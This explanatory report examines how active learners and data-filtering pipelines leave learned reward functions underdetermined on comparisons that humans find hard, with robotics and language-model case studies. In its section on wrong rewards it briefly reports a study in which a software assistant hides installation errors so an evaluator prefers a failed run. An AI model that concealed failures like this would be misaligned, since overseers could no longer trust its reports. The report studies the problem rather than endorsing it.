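# Selection bias when reward learners avoid questions humans find hard

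## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what makes a comparison hard

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices or behaviour, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote. The result is a reward function, which gives each possible behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better behaviour. For many tasks, such as summarising a news article well or choosing how fast a robot should reach across a kitchen table, nobody can write this function by hand. But people can usually compare two attempts and pick the better one, and a system can learn a good deal from many such picks.

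In a comparison, a person sees two options and says which is better. A comparison is hard when people cannot answer it confidently or consistently. Hard comparisons tend to drop out of the data, and whether this matters depends on how a system turns choices into a reward.

### From choices to scores

A person sees two options, A and B, and says which is better. After many comparisons, a fitting procedure searches for scores that would explain the stored choices. The function that produces the scores, usually a neural network, is the reward model.

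The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, then

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). The person picks A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. The formula therefore implies that comparisons are harder, and people's answers less consistent, when the two options are closer in reward.

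The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the penalty that training minimises. For each comparison it is −log P, where P is the probability that the current scores give to the option the person chose. The penalty is 0.05 if the scores put the chosen option ahead by 3, 0.69 if they put the two options level, and 3.05 if they put the rejected option ahead by 3. If 100 people answer the same comparison and 73 choose A, the total penalty is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. The learner can therefore infer the size of the gap, as well as its direction, from how people's answers split.

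The fit to the choices depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for a language model, even adding a different constant for each request leaves the fit unchanged. This is harmless when a system only has to choose between answers to one request.

More importantly, most scores have little direct evidence behind them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from what it shares with other answers. In robotics, these shared features are often explicit. The reward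 is a weighted sum of features such as speed, height above the table and distance to the nearest person, and the learner needs only the weights. In a language model, the features form inside a neural network and nobody chooses them. Either way, a reward model also scores options that no one ever compared, which raises the question of what those scores are based on.

### Where the method is in use

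In robotics, comparisons let people teach a robot without demonstrating the task, which is awkward with a many-jointed arm. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, had people choose between pairs of robot movements in simulation and on a real Fetch robot. Researchers still use comparisons, but now alongside other methods. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 recent methods into five families, only one of which centres on judging which behaviour is better. Others estimate whether a task is finished or how far along it is. Some systems combine these judgments. Robometer, for example, uses one network to predict progress, success and preference.

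Language-model developers use comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of today's training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It is the main method for training style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, has no separate reward model, but it trains on the same kind of comparisons and so depends on which ones the data contain.

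### Two ways for hard comparisons to go missing

Some hard comparisons are never asked. Human answers take time and money, so researchers build active learners, which choose the next comparison to ask. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot knows only that its user's preferred speed lies somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. A simple strategy would halve that range by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but the question is useless in practice because nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues instead propose maximising information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty from one answer, which favours questions that the person can answer confidently. Researchers also study active selection for language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that some pairs of answers are more informative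 than others.

Other hard comparisons reach a person but are later lost from the data. The annotator may record a tie, meaning neither option is better, or skip the question. The people who prepare the data may then remove ties, skips and items on which annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverging Preferences* that NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers, originally left out samples with high disagreement. They restored those samples to study them. The answer format also affects whether difficulty is recorded. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, on which an annotator who sees no difference must still pick a side. Developers commonly reduce even graded answers to A or B before fitting the reward model, so the data no longer distinguish a reluctant choice from an emphatic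 one.

Both routes can produce selection bias, an error that arises because a comparison's difficulty, or the answer it would have received, affects whether it appears in the data.

### Why a comparison is hard

In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is hard only when the reward gap between the options is small. The choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second is hard in this way, because the person understands both options but has almost no reason to prefer either.

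Other comparisons are hard because the annotator cannot check the answers, even when the gap in quality is large. One of two long proofs may contain a false step, or one of two programs in an unfamiliar language may fail on unusual input. A HelpSteer2 item that Zhang and colleagues reproduce asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, a number whose powers run through every member of the group. One answer offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers instead. An annotator without training in number theory might well miss this error, which a number theorist would spot at once. Hiring annotators with the right expertise is possible but expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label medical answers. Limited attention can cause similar difficulty. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker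 and Bobu, 2026), a user teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee pays little attention to how close it comes to the person, so that distance has no influence on the teaching even though it is in plain view.

A third source of difficulty is ambiguity in the request. One HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", PostgreSQL being a database program. One answer describes the program in the first person, and the other displays a database command line and waits for input. Both readings are sensible, and the annotator can't know which one the user meant. A comparison can also be hard when the request is clear but two values conflict. In one example, the user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer declines on the grounds that no such way is acceptable, and the other lists some. An annotator who cares about both helpfulness and harm may find it hard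 to choose, and a reward model has to combine both into one number.

Finally, different people may want different things. In one example, annotators compare two answers about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Each annotator may know at once which they prefer, so this comparison is hard only for the group, whose members disagree. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements in the two datasets they studied to taste and unclear requests, not mistakes. Sorting the disagreements by cause also took judgment. When three of the researchers classified the same examples separately, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, partly because a single disagreement often has several causes.

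These differences determine how much harm a missing comparison is likely to do. If the learner never finds out whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second and guesses wrong, the user loses only the tiny reward gap between them. If it guesses wrong about the two proofs, the user loses the whole difference between a true result and a false one. Missing comparisons between conflicting values also do harm, because whatever trade-off the reward happens to make will carry over to every similar request.

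The formula handles disagreement between people worst. Suppose half of all users prefer the short answer with a reward gap of 3, and the other half prefer the long one just as strongly. Together they choose the short answer 50% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0. Users who were all indifferent would produce the same data. A developer who drops the pair as a near-tie therefore discards a question on which every user has a strong preference.

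A comparison between nearly equal options can still be informative. Two robot movements can be nearly equal because they are nearly identical, or because large advantages cancel out, as when one is much faster and the other keeps much further from the person. In the second case, the user's indifference shows how much speed is worth how much distance, and that trade-off will affect many other choices, including some where one option is much better than the other.

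### What it means for a reward to be underdetermined

This report examines the claim that learned rewards are underdetermined on hard cases because active learners avoid hard comparisons and data pipelines discard them. A reward is underdetermined on a case when several rewards fit the collected answers equally well but disagree about that case. The system then behaves according to whichever of these rewards training happened to produce.

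*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. It treats a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward and returns what the learner would observe given unlimited data. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable if f(R₁) = f(R₂). A second function g represents what the reward is used for, such as computing the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). Adding the same constant to all the scores passes this test, since it never changes which option scores highest.

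The claim therefore requires more than the absence of hard comparisons. The remaining comparisons must also leave the reward undetermined, and the rewards that fit them must lead to different decisions. Neither is guaranteed. Suppose nobody ever compares A with B, but people choose A over a third option C 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, those figures correspond to reward gaps of 2 and 1, so the gap between A and B has to be 1. However, the usual guarantees assume wide sampling. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that fitting recovers an annotator's preferences up to a constant if every possible pair has some chance of being shown. A learner or filter that excludes a class of pairs breaks that condition, so the theorem no longer applies, although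 the fit could still succeed.

Collecting more answers of the same kind reduces noise, the random scatter in the answers, but does not resolve underdetermination. When the true reward gap is 1, a hundred independent answers to one comparison estimate it with a standard error of about 0.23, and ten thousand reduce that to about 0.02. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs small decision problems in which a learner sees every possible comparison of short stretches of behaviour, without errors, and can still arrive at a reward that recommends the wrong action. Skalse and colleagues show that noise can even help. With unlimited data, answers that vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts carry strictly more information than perfectly consistent ones, because how often the answers vary reveals the size of the gaps, while consistent answers reveal only their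 order.

An experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues gives direct evidence that reward models can be underdetermined in practice. They trained 25 reward models per task at each of several sizes, varying only the random seeds. On familiar data, the models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they chose differently more than half the time, for both summaries and a helpful assistant. The experiment does not show that missing hard comparisons were the cause, because the team did not vary which comparisons the models were trained on.

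A learned reward can also be wrong even when the data are sufficient to determine it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe a software assistant that can hide error messages during an installation. An evaluator who sees no error assumes all went well and prefers the run with the hidden failure. Further comparisons from the same evaluator reinforce the mistake. AI judges that stand in for people carry a similar risk, and *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) finds that active selection can expose biases that would have balanced out over an ordinary sample of comparisons.

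Whether a learned reward is wrong or only underdetermined can depend on what the learner assumes about people. Lang and colleagues also consider a learner that knows exactly what the evaluator could see and what the evaluator believed about the rest, so it no longer mistakes a clean screen for a clean installation. In some settings this is enough to recover the true reward up to a constant, but in others some ambiguity remains no matter how much of this feedback the learner gets. Discarding comparisons can also leave a reward underdetermined instead of wrong. If annotators reliably prefer the more persuasive of two proofs whether or not it is valid, keeping their answers teaches the reward model to value persuasion, whereas dropping them may leave the reward for such proofs undetermined.

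## Why active learners choose easy questions

An active learner can come to prefer easy comparisons even if no one tells it to spare people effort. Bıyık and colleagues show how, in robotics, this preference follows from the single goal of learning as much as possible about the reward from the next answer. Their argument also shows when a hard comparison is only postponed and when the learner never asks it.

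### From answers to beliefs

In Bıyık and colleagues' driving task, the reward depends on four features: how well the car keeps to the centre of a lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. The robot has to learn the weights of these features, written ω.

The robot starts with a probability for every possible ω and updates it after each answer with Bayes' rule:

P(ω | answer) ∝ P(answer | ω) × P(ω)

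The Bradley–Terry model gives P(answer | ω). Suppose only two rewards are possible and both are equally likely. The user would choose option A over option B 95% of the time under reward 1, but only 5% of the time under reward 2. If the user chooses A, the probability of reward 1 rises from 50% to 95%.

Planning the best sequence of comparisons in advance is computationally intractable, so the robot picks one comparison at a time. What it learns then depends on how it scores each candidate comparison.

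### Volume removal and its flaw

A popular scoring rule at the time was volume removal. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies the probability of each ω by P(answer | ω). The results no longer add up to 1, and the shortfall, before the learner rescales them, is the volume removed. Let p be the chance that the person picks A, averaged over everything the learner still considers possible. Answer A removes a volume of 1 − p, and answer B removes p. The expected volume removed is therefore

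p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This peaks at 0.5 when p is 50%, so the rule favours comparisons whose answer the learner cannot predict.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing two identical movements achieves the maximum volume removal. The person picks either one with probability p = 50%, whatever their preferences. The answer halves the probability of every ω, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling returns the belief to what it was before, so the learner learns nothing. According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best comparison tends to stop at some other, local optimum.

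### Information gain

Their replacement is information gain, which measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The gain from a comparison is

information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω)

H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The subtracted term is the person's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable their choice would be even to someone who knew exactly what they wanted. A comparison scores well when the learner cannot predict the answer but the person could give it confidently, whatever their preferences.

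The following table scores three comparisons for a learner that considers two rewards equally likely.

| Comparison | Chance of choosing A under reward 1 / reward 2 | Expected volume removed | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 50% / 50% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 60% / 40% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
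| Easy | 95% / 5% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The learner assigns each answer a 50% probability in all three cases, so volume removal scores them equally. Information gain is about 25 times as high for the easy comparison as for the hard one. Easy comparisons score higher because a noisy answer provides little evidence about which reward is the true one, not because the formula includes a bonus for ease.

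### When postponement becomes omission

A learner may still choose a low-scoring comparison later, because easy comparisons lose value as the person answers them. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move and how close its arm may pass to the user. The easy comparison in the table is about speed and the hard one is about distance, and an answer about one reveals nothing about the other.

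The robot first asks about speed and expects to gain 0.71 bits. If the user's errors are independent each time, it expects only about 0.17 bits from asking again, because it can now largely predict the answer. If the first two answers agree, it expects about 0.01 bits from a third. It still expects 0.03 bits from the comparison about distance, so it asks that third. A real reward has more than two unknowns, so the robot may ask many easy comparisons first, but if it chose only by information gain, it would eventually ask the hard one.

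A limit on the number of questions keeps a learner from reaching the ones it puts off. In the user studies by Bıyık and colleagues, each method could ask for only 15 comparisons to learn what a person wanted.

The same paper also gives a principled rule for when to stop asking. It assigns each comparison a cost, which may reflect the time it takes to answer, how many similar comparisons the person has already seen, or how hard it is to interpret. The robot picks the comparison with the highest information gain minus cost and stops when that difference is negative for every comparison. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, because several answers together can never yield more information than the sum of what each would yield now. So if no single comparison is worth its cost, no series of them is either.

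In the example, suppose each answer carries a penalty equivalent to 0.05 bits. The robot asks about speed twice, gets the same answer both times and stops. It has learned nothing about the right distance. The rule is optimal only in that it maximises bits minus the penalty. A bit about speed counts as much as a bit about passing too close to someone, because the objective doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do.

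The cost assigned to each question can also steer the learner away from particular kinds of comparison. In their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues gave a lower cost to comparisons whose two options differed mainly in one feature, reasoning that people may find them easier to interpret. Questions about trade-offs, such as whether much more speed is worth much less distance, therefore have a higher cost.

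Penalizing questions for the time they take discourages a learner from asking ones that need careful checking. *Beyond Labels* (2026) defines the cost of a question as the expected number of seconds a person needs to answer it, and aims for the most information per unit of time. Comparisons of long texts score poorly on this measure. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who only had to choose between two long answers to a deliberately challenging request took an average of 419 seconds. Such a comparison would have to yield about seven times as much information as a one-minute comparison to score equally well.

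### What the experiments found

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, the driving task, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches around obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of weights to simulate 100 users, whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The learner chose from 500,000 ready-made pairs. In all four tasks, the learned weights came to point in the same direction as the true weights after fewer questions with information gain than with volume removal.

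The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, but information gain's advantage over randomly chosen pairs was slight. Much of the difference in difficulty between the two methods therefore comes from how hard volume removal's comparisons are. The simulations give only weak evidence that information gain collects much easier data than random selection would.

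The stopping rule ended the process close to the best point in every task. However, the team had set the costs using simulated users whose true weights they knew, so that the process would stop when learning levelled off. A robot in someone's kitchen would not know its user's true weights.

The user studies had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the real Fetch robot. In each experiment, a participant answered 30 forced-choice comparisons in random order, 15 generated by information gain and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which method had produced which. After each comparison, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. They rated the information-gain comparisons as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't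 distinguish, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant for driving and tossing.

At the end of the driving and tossing experiments, each participant saw two movements, one optimised for the reward learned with information gain and one for the reward learned with volume removal. On average, participants preferred the information gain movement (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that, in small problems, the easier questions chosen by information gain produced a better reward than those chosen by volume removal. The reward had only four features in the driving, tossing and reaching simulations, so a few well-chosen answers could constrain all the weights. The studies with people did not include random selection, and a single preferred movement cannot show whether the reward was right about the comparisons the learner had skipped.

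### The assumed model of human error

The learner calculates the person's uncertainty from its model of how people make mistakes, rather than measuring it, and its preference for easy comparisons depends entirely on that model. If the learner assumed that people never make mistakes, the subtracted term would be 0 for every comparison. The comparison with the highest information gain would then be the one that best halved the remaining possibilities, and the robot would again ask whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

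The Bradley–Terry model is a reasonable description of one kind of difficulty, which is comparing options with similar rewards. In *S-EPOA* (2024), a study of simulated control tasks, people watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, such as the one where a cheetah-like robot ran faster. The smaller the true difference in reward between two clips, the less often people chose the one with the higher reward. *S-EPOA* adds that this problem can be particularly severe when a learner selects comparisons for being "informative".

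The model does not cover difficulty unrelated to the reward gap, such as a hidden error in one of two long proofs. If annotators miss the error and split 60/40, but the learner predicts a large gap, it will class the comparison as easy, ask about it and treat the answer as far more reliable than it is. The learner then misinterprets a hard comparison instead of avoiding it. Avoidance is a risk mainly for comparisons the learner predicts to be close.

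Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as accurate as its model of the human. They show how to learn a user's overall level of noise along with the weights, but this is a single setting for all comparisons, so it cannot identify the few that a particular person is unable to judge. Under different assumptions, Laidlaw and Russell reached the opposite conclusion, that decisions made under uncertainty can make preferences easier to learn.

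### How language-model pipelines choose comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues maintain a belief over a handful of weights, but the reward model for a language model can have billions of parameters, far too many to do this exactly. Recent methods approximate the belief, often by training an ensemble, which is a set of reward models or of output layers ("heads") on a shared network, each trained from a different starting point. Where their predictions differ, the data do not yet determine the reward.

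*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses 20 such heads. The language model writes 20 answers to each request, and each head votes for the one it scores highest. Requests with split votes go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest itself. On one small model, this took about 27,000 outside labels, compared with 64,000 for a baseline that chose pairs passively. But agreement among the heads did not guarantee a correct label. In an audit of 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled itself, its labels matched the labeller's 76.4% of the time.

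Before choosing a pair, the method also averages the entropy of the heads' individual predictions. This average is the person's-uncertainty term from information gain, with the 20 heads in place of the possible rewards. Singhal and colleagues use the term as a cutoff, whereas Bıyık and colleagues subtract it. They exclude any pair for which the typical head gives a probability between about 29% and 71%, and they drop a request if this excludes all its pairs. This cutoff would exclude the 60/40 comparison in the table. The filter removed about 5.5% of the training samples and brought a small but consistent improvement.

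Singhal and colleagues describe the excluded pairs as "intrinsically ambiguous", but in their experiments every excluded pair had a definite answer, because the labeller was another reward model that always chose the answer it scored higher. The filter excluded these pairs because the ensemble predicted a near-tie.

Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty without a full ensemble. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) fit a bell-shaped distribution over only the roughly 512 parameters in the reward model's last layer. Their learner picks a promising answer and then a rival, favouring a mixture of strong rivals and rivals against which the outcome is most uncertain. They point out that selection by ensemble disagreement goes back to the original 2017 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback,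 where it worsened results on some tasks.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply Fisher information, a classical measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. In one dimension, a comparison contributes

(difference in features)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the person picks the first option. Two nearly identical answers contribute almost nothing, because their features barely differ. Lopsided pairs contribute little too, since p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at 50/50 to about 0.05 at 95/5. The best comparisons therefore have clearly different features but only a moderate reward gap. Shen and colleagues compare the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, and the rules based on Fisher information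 performed best and most consistently. *ActiveDPO* (2025) carries a related idea over to direct preference optimisation, using the gradients of the language model's implicit reward to find pairs about which it is uncertain.

Shen and colleagues note that information gain coincides with the criterion based on p(1 − p) when the learner's belief is a narrow bell curve, even though p(1 − p) is largest when the person is least sure. The learner favours questions with confident answers most strongly while its belief is still broad, which fits Bıyık and colleagues' finding that their comparisons were particularly easy at the start.

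Recent work disagrees about which questions to ask. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues for asking about near-ties. Its goal is to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair, so a pair needs no more labels once the learner is confident which answer is better, even if it is very unsure how much better. Labels should go instead to pairs where the estimated gap between the answers could still favor either one.

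In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing answers with a large predicted difference in quality. They collected candidate answers from 30 language models and tested rules that seek such pairs. One such rule raised a fine-tuned model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.016 for a rule that seeks the most uncertain pairs. For reward models, the gains on a separate benchmark were 0.339 with the large-difference rule, 0.278 with random pairs and 0.297 with the most uncertain pairs. Obvious comparisons did best of the three on both tasks, but uncertain pairs did much worse than obvious ones only in fine-tuning. They suggest that comparisons between similarly strong answers give a noisier training signal.

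Papers even give conflicting descriptions of Active Preference Learning, a frequent baseline that Muldrew and colleagues introduced in 2024. Shen and colleagues describe its certainty rule as choosing the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, whereas *CoAct* (2026) describes it as choosing the pairs the model is least certain about. Researchers who use this baseline may therefore be comparing their methods with opposite rules.

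### Whether any method accounts for the annotator

All of these rules work from the model's own predictions. An overview in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists selection criteria such as entropy, gradients, prompt diversity and Fisher information, none of which concerns whether the annotator can judge the answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) states the usual assumption that the randomness in Bradley–Terry choices accounts for all the irreducible noise in people's judgments. Under that assumption, a comparison between proofs that nobody can check looks the same as one between two almost equally good answers.

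Experiments seldom test the assumption, because machines usually give the answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports one of the largest savings from active selection. Its method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match conventional training on 200,000. A reward model trained on real human feedback simulated the choices, with errors drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula. The simulated annotators were therefore unsure only when two rewards were close, and never because they lacked expertise or were inattentive.

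Two proposals partly relax the assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a reliability parameter, so the learner can choose the annotator as well as the comparison. This can identify careless annotators, but not the comparisons that even careful annotators find hard. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* lets the error vary between comparisons and accounts for it when selecting them, but it models the errors of an AI judge rather than those of people.

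Two robotics methods account for how hard people find comparisons, and both ask fewer of the hard ones. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) records when a person cannot say which of two movements is better, and trains a network to predict this for new pairs. The learner then asks more of the comparisons it predicts people can judge. The prediction also enters the robot's own training, where the learned preference has a weight of 0.4 and the predicted ease of comparison has a weight of 0.6, so the robot is rewarded for moving in ways that people can easily tell apart. *CLARIFY* (2025) similarly filters candidates to raise the share of clearly distinguishable pairs, then picks those on which its reward models disagree most.

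How much this affects deployed language models depends on whether developers use active selection, and the case for using it is mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with one active rule on models of up to 7 billion parameters, using AI judges. The active rule brought little or no consistent improvement in win rates and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did help one fragile 2-billion-parameter model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports gains from active selection in control tasks with error-free synthetic labels, but apparently none over random selection with labels from a crowd of real annotators. Under random selection, annotators see hard comparisons about as often as they arise, so these comparisons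 can be lost only after an annotator has seen them.

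## Which comparisons drop out of language-model preference data

A hard comparison that reaches an annotator can still be dropped in several ways before training starts. NVIDIA documents the steps in unusual detail for HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 annotators took part and that each comparison went to three to five of them. The team then filtered their answers and combined them into a single label.

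### Requests that nobody rates

Some requests drop out before anyone compares two answers to them. The team took requests from real chatbot conversations and removed those with potentially unsafe content or personal data. Annotators could then flag any remaining task, and a single flag ended it without a rating. The flags cover requests for copyrighted text, answers longer than 2,000 words, events after July 2024 and tasks beyond the models' abilities, such as opening a web page. They also cover unsafe content and any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's intention. The data therefore include no comparisons for a user's question about what to do when feeling depressed, or for a novelist's request about a hero who has to build a bomb.

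These rules sort requests by topic, not difficulty, but they still remove many hard comparisons. Some are hard because annotators can't check the answers, as in medicine or law, and others because helpfulness conflicts with caution.

Other exclusions depend on which annotators a developer can hire. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) relied on about 1,000 annotators in the United States. These annotators were not expected to know other languages or how to program, so the team filtered out non-English requests and those containing code. For the later HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's contractors recruited people with science degrees, software engineering experience or fluency in the relevant language, so that dataset includes comparisons the HelpSteer2 annotators could not have judged.

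Developers may also have reason to remove trivial requests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often have no real preference about greetings and routine factual exchanges, and rate them only because the task requires it. It suggests filtering these exchanges out or using them only for basic quality checks.

### A scale without a middle

HelpSteer3-Preference annotators had seven options for each pair of responses, none of which was a tie. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or choose "neither response is valid".

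NVIDIA had used the same options for HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of comparisons collected alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. Their data give this argument some support. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. If annotators had been able to choose a tie, many of those preferences might not have been recorded.

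But some pairs really are tied, and under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, annotators should then slightly prefer the shorter response. If three annotators see no difference and all follow this rule, the comparison stays in the data but looks like a unanimous preference for brevity, with no record that it was a tie.

Meta also required annotators to choose a response when it collected more than a million comparisons for its 2023 model Llama 2. Annotators then graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last grade covers both responses that seemed nearly equal and responses the annotator couldn't judge, so it does not show whether the reward gap is small or unknown.

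A tie button does not solve this problem by itself. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could record a tie, but "both bad" and "cannot judge" shared a single label.

Meta selected its safety data more directly. The company left out every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer safer responses. Whether a comparison between a safe and an unsafe response stayed in the data therefore depended on which one the annotator chose. The excluded choices may have been mistakes, but in some cases the annotator could have thought the safe response was needlessly unhelpful.

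### Skips and pairs of bad answers

In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vote for "neither response is valid" removes the comparison, even if every other annotator picked a winner. The guidelines reserve this option for egregious failures, but even infrequent votes for it could remove many comparisons. If each annotator independently had a 5% chance of choosing it, the rule would remove about 14% of comparisons with three annotators and 23% of those with five.

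When a request is too hard for the models, annotators may still find the comparison easy, in the sense that they see at once that both responses fail. Removing these comparisons leaves the reward model with few examples of how to rank two serious failures.

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could also skip tasks they could not rate effectively. Wang and colleagues report that under 10% of comparisons had fewer than three useful annotations, because annotators either skipped the task or found both responses invalid. This figure combines both reasons and excludes comparisons that lost one or two annotations but still had three, so it isn't a skip rate.

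Chatbot Arena provides better evidence of how often people reject both answers. On this public website, which uses votes to rank models, visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for either one, a tie or "both are bad". Many voters are ordinary users rather than paid annotators. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" made up 17.0% of votes and ties 18.7%, so more than a third of votes had no winner.

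The share of "both are bad" votes also depends on when people vote. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed, and found that this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. Votes for a winner fell by almost as much, while ties stayed flat. The trend persisted when they compared the same voter over time and when they controlled for the kind of request. If a developer removed every "both are bad" vote, a pair of answers that yielded a usable preference in 2023 might yield none a year later, even though neither answer had become worse.

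### How several opinions become one label

The HelpSteer3 team converts each annotation to a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). It keeps the three scores that agree most and discards the rest as outliers. If the highest and lowest of the three differ by more than 2, it excludes the comparison. Otherwise it averages the three and rounds to the nearest whole number. Comparisons that round to 0 appear in the public dataset as ties, but the team does not train its reward models on them.

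The table applies these rules to some possible sets of annotations.

| Scores from annotators | Scores kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Average rounds to 0: released as a tie, absent from training |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Spread of 4: excluded |
| −3, −2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Average rounds to 2: trains the model that Response 2 is better |
| 2, 3, 3, neither valid | None | Removed because of one vote |
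| −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | Trains the model that Response 1 is slightly better, even if all three saw a tie and picked the shorter response |

Together, the last two filters leave only comparisons whose retained scores all favour the same response. Because the scale has no 0, three scores that point in different directions can pass the spread limit only if they are all −1 or 1, and such a set always averages to a tie and is dropped.

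Yet the third row shows that such a label can hide real dissent. Two of five annotators preferred Response 1, one of them strongly, and both scores are dropped as outliers. The spread limit can never exclude a comparison with five valid scores, because at least three of the five must favour the same response and scores on one side differ by at most 2. A fourth or fifth annotator can therefore turn a comparison that would have been excluded into one that looks unanimous.

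HelpSteer2 followed a similar procedure with ratings of individual responses on a five-point scale. When the first three annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, the team recruited two more and later kept only the three ratings that agreed most. It also removed annotations from people whom the contractor considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. This removes careless work, but it may also remove the work of careful readers with unusual tastes. In all, Wang and colleagues excluded about half of the individual annotations. The final disagreement filter removed about 10% of the comparisons.

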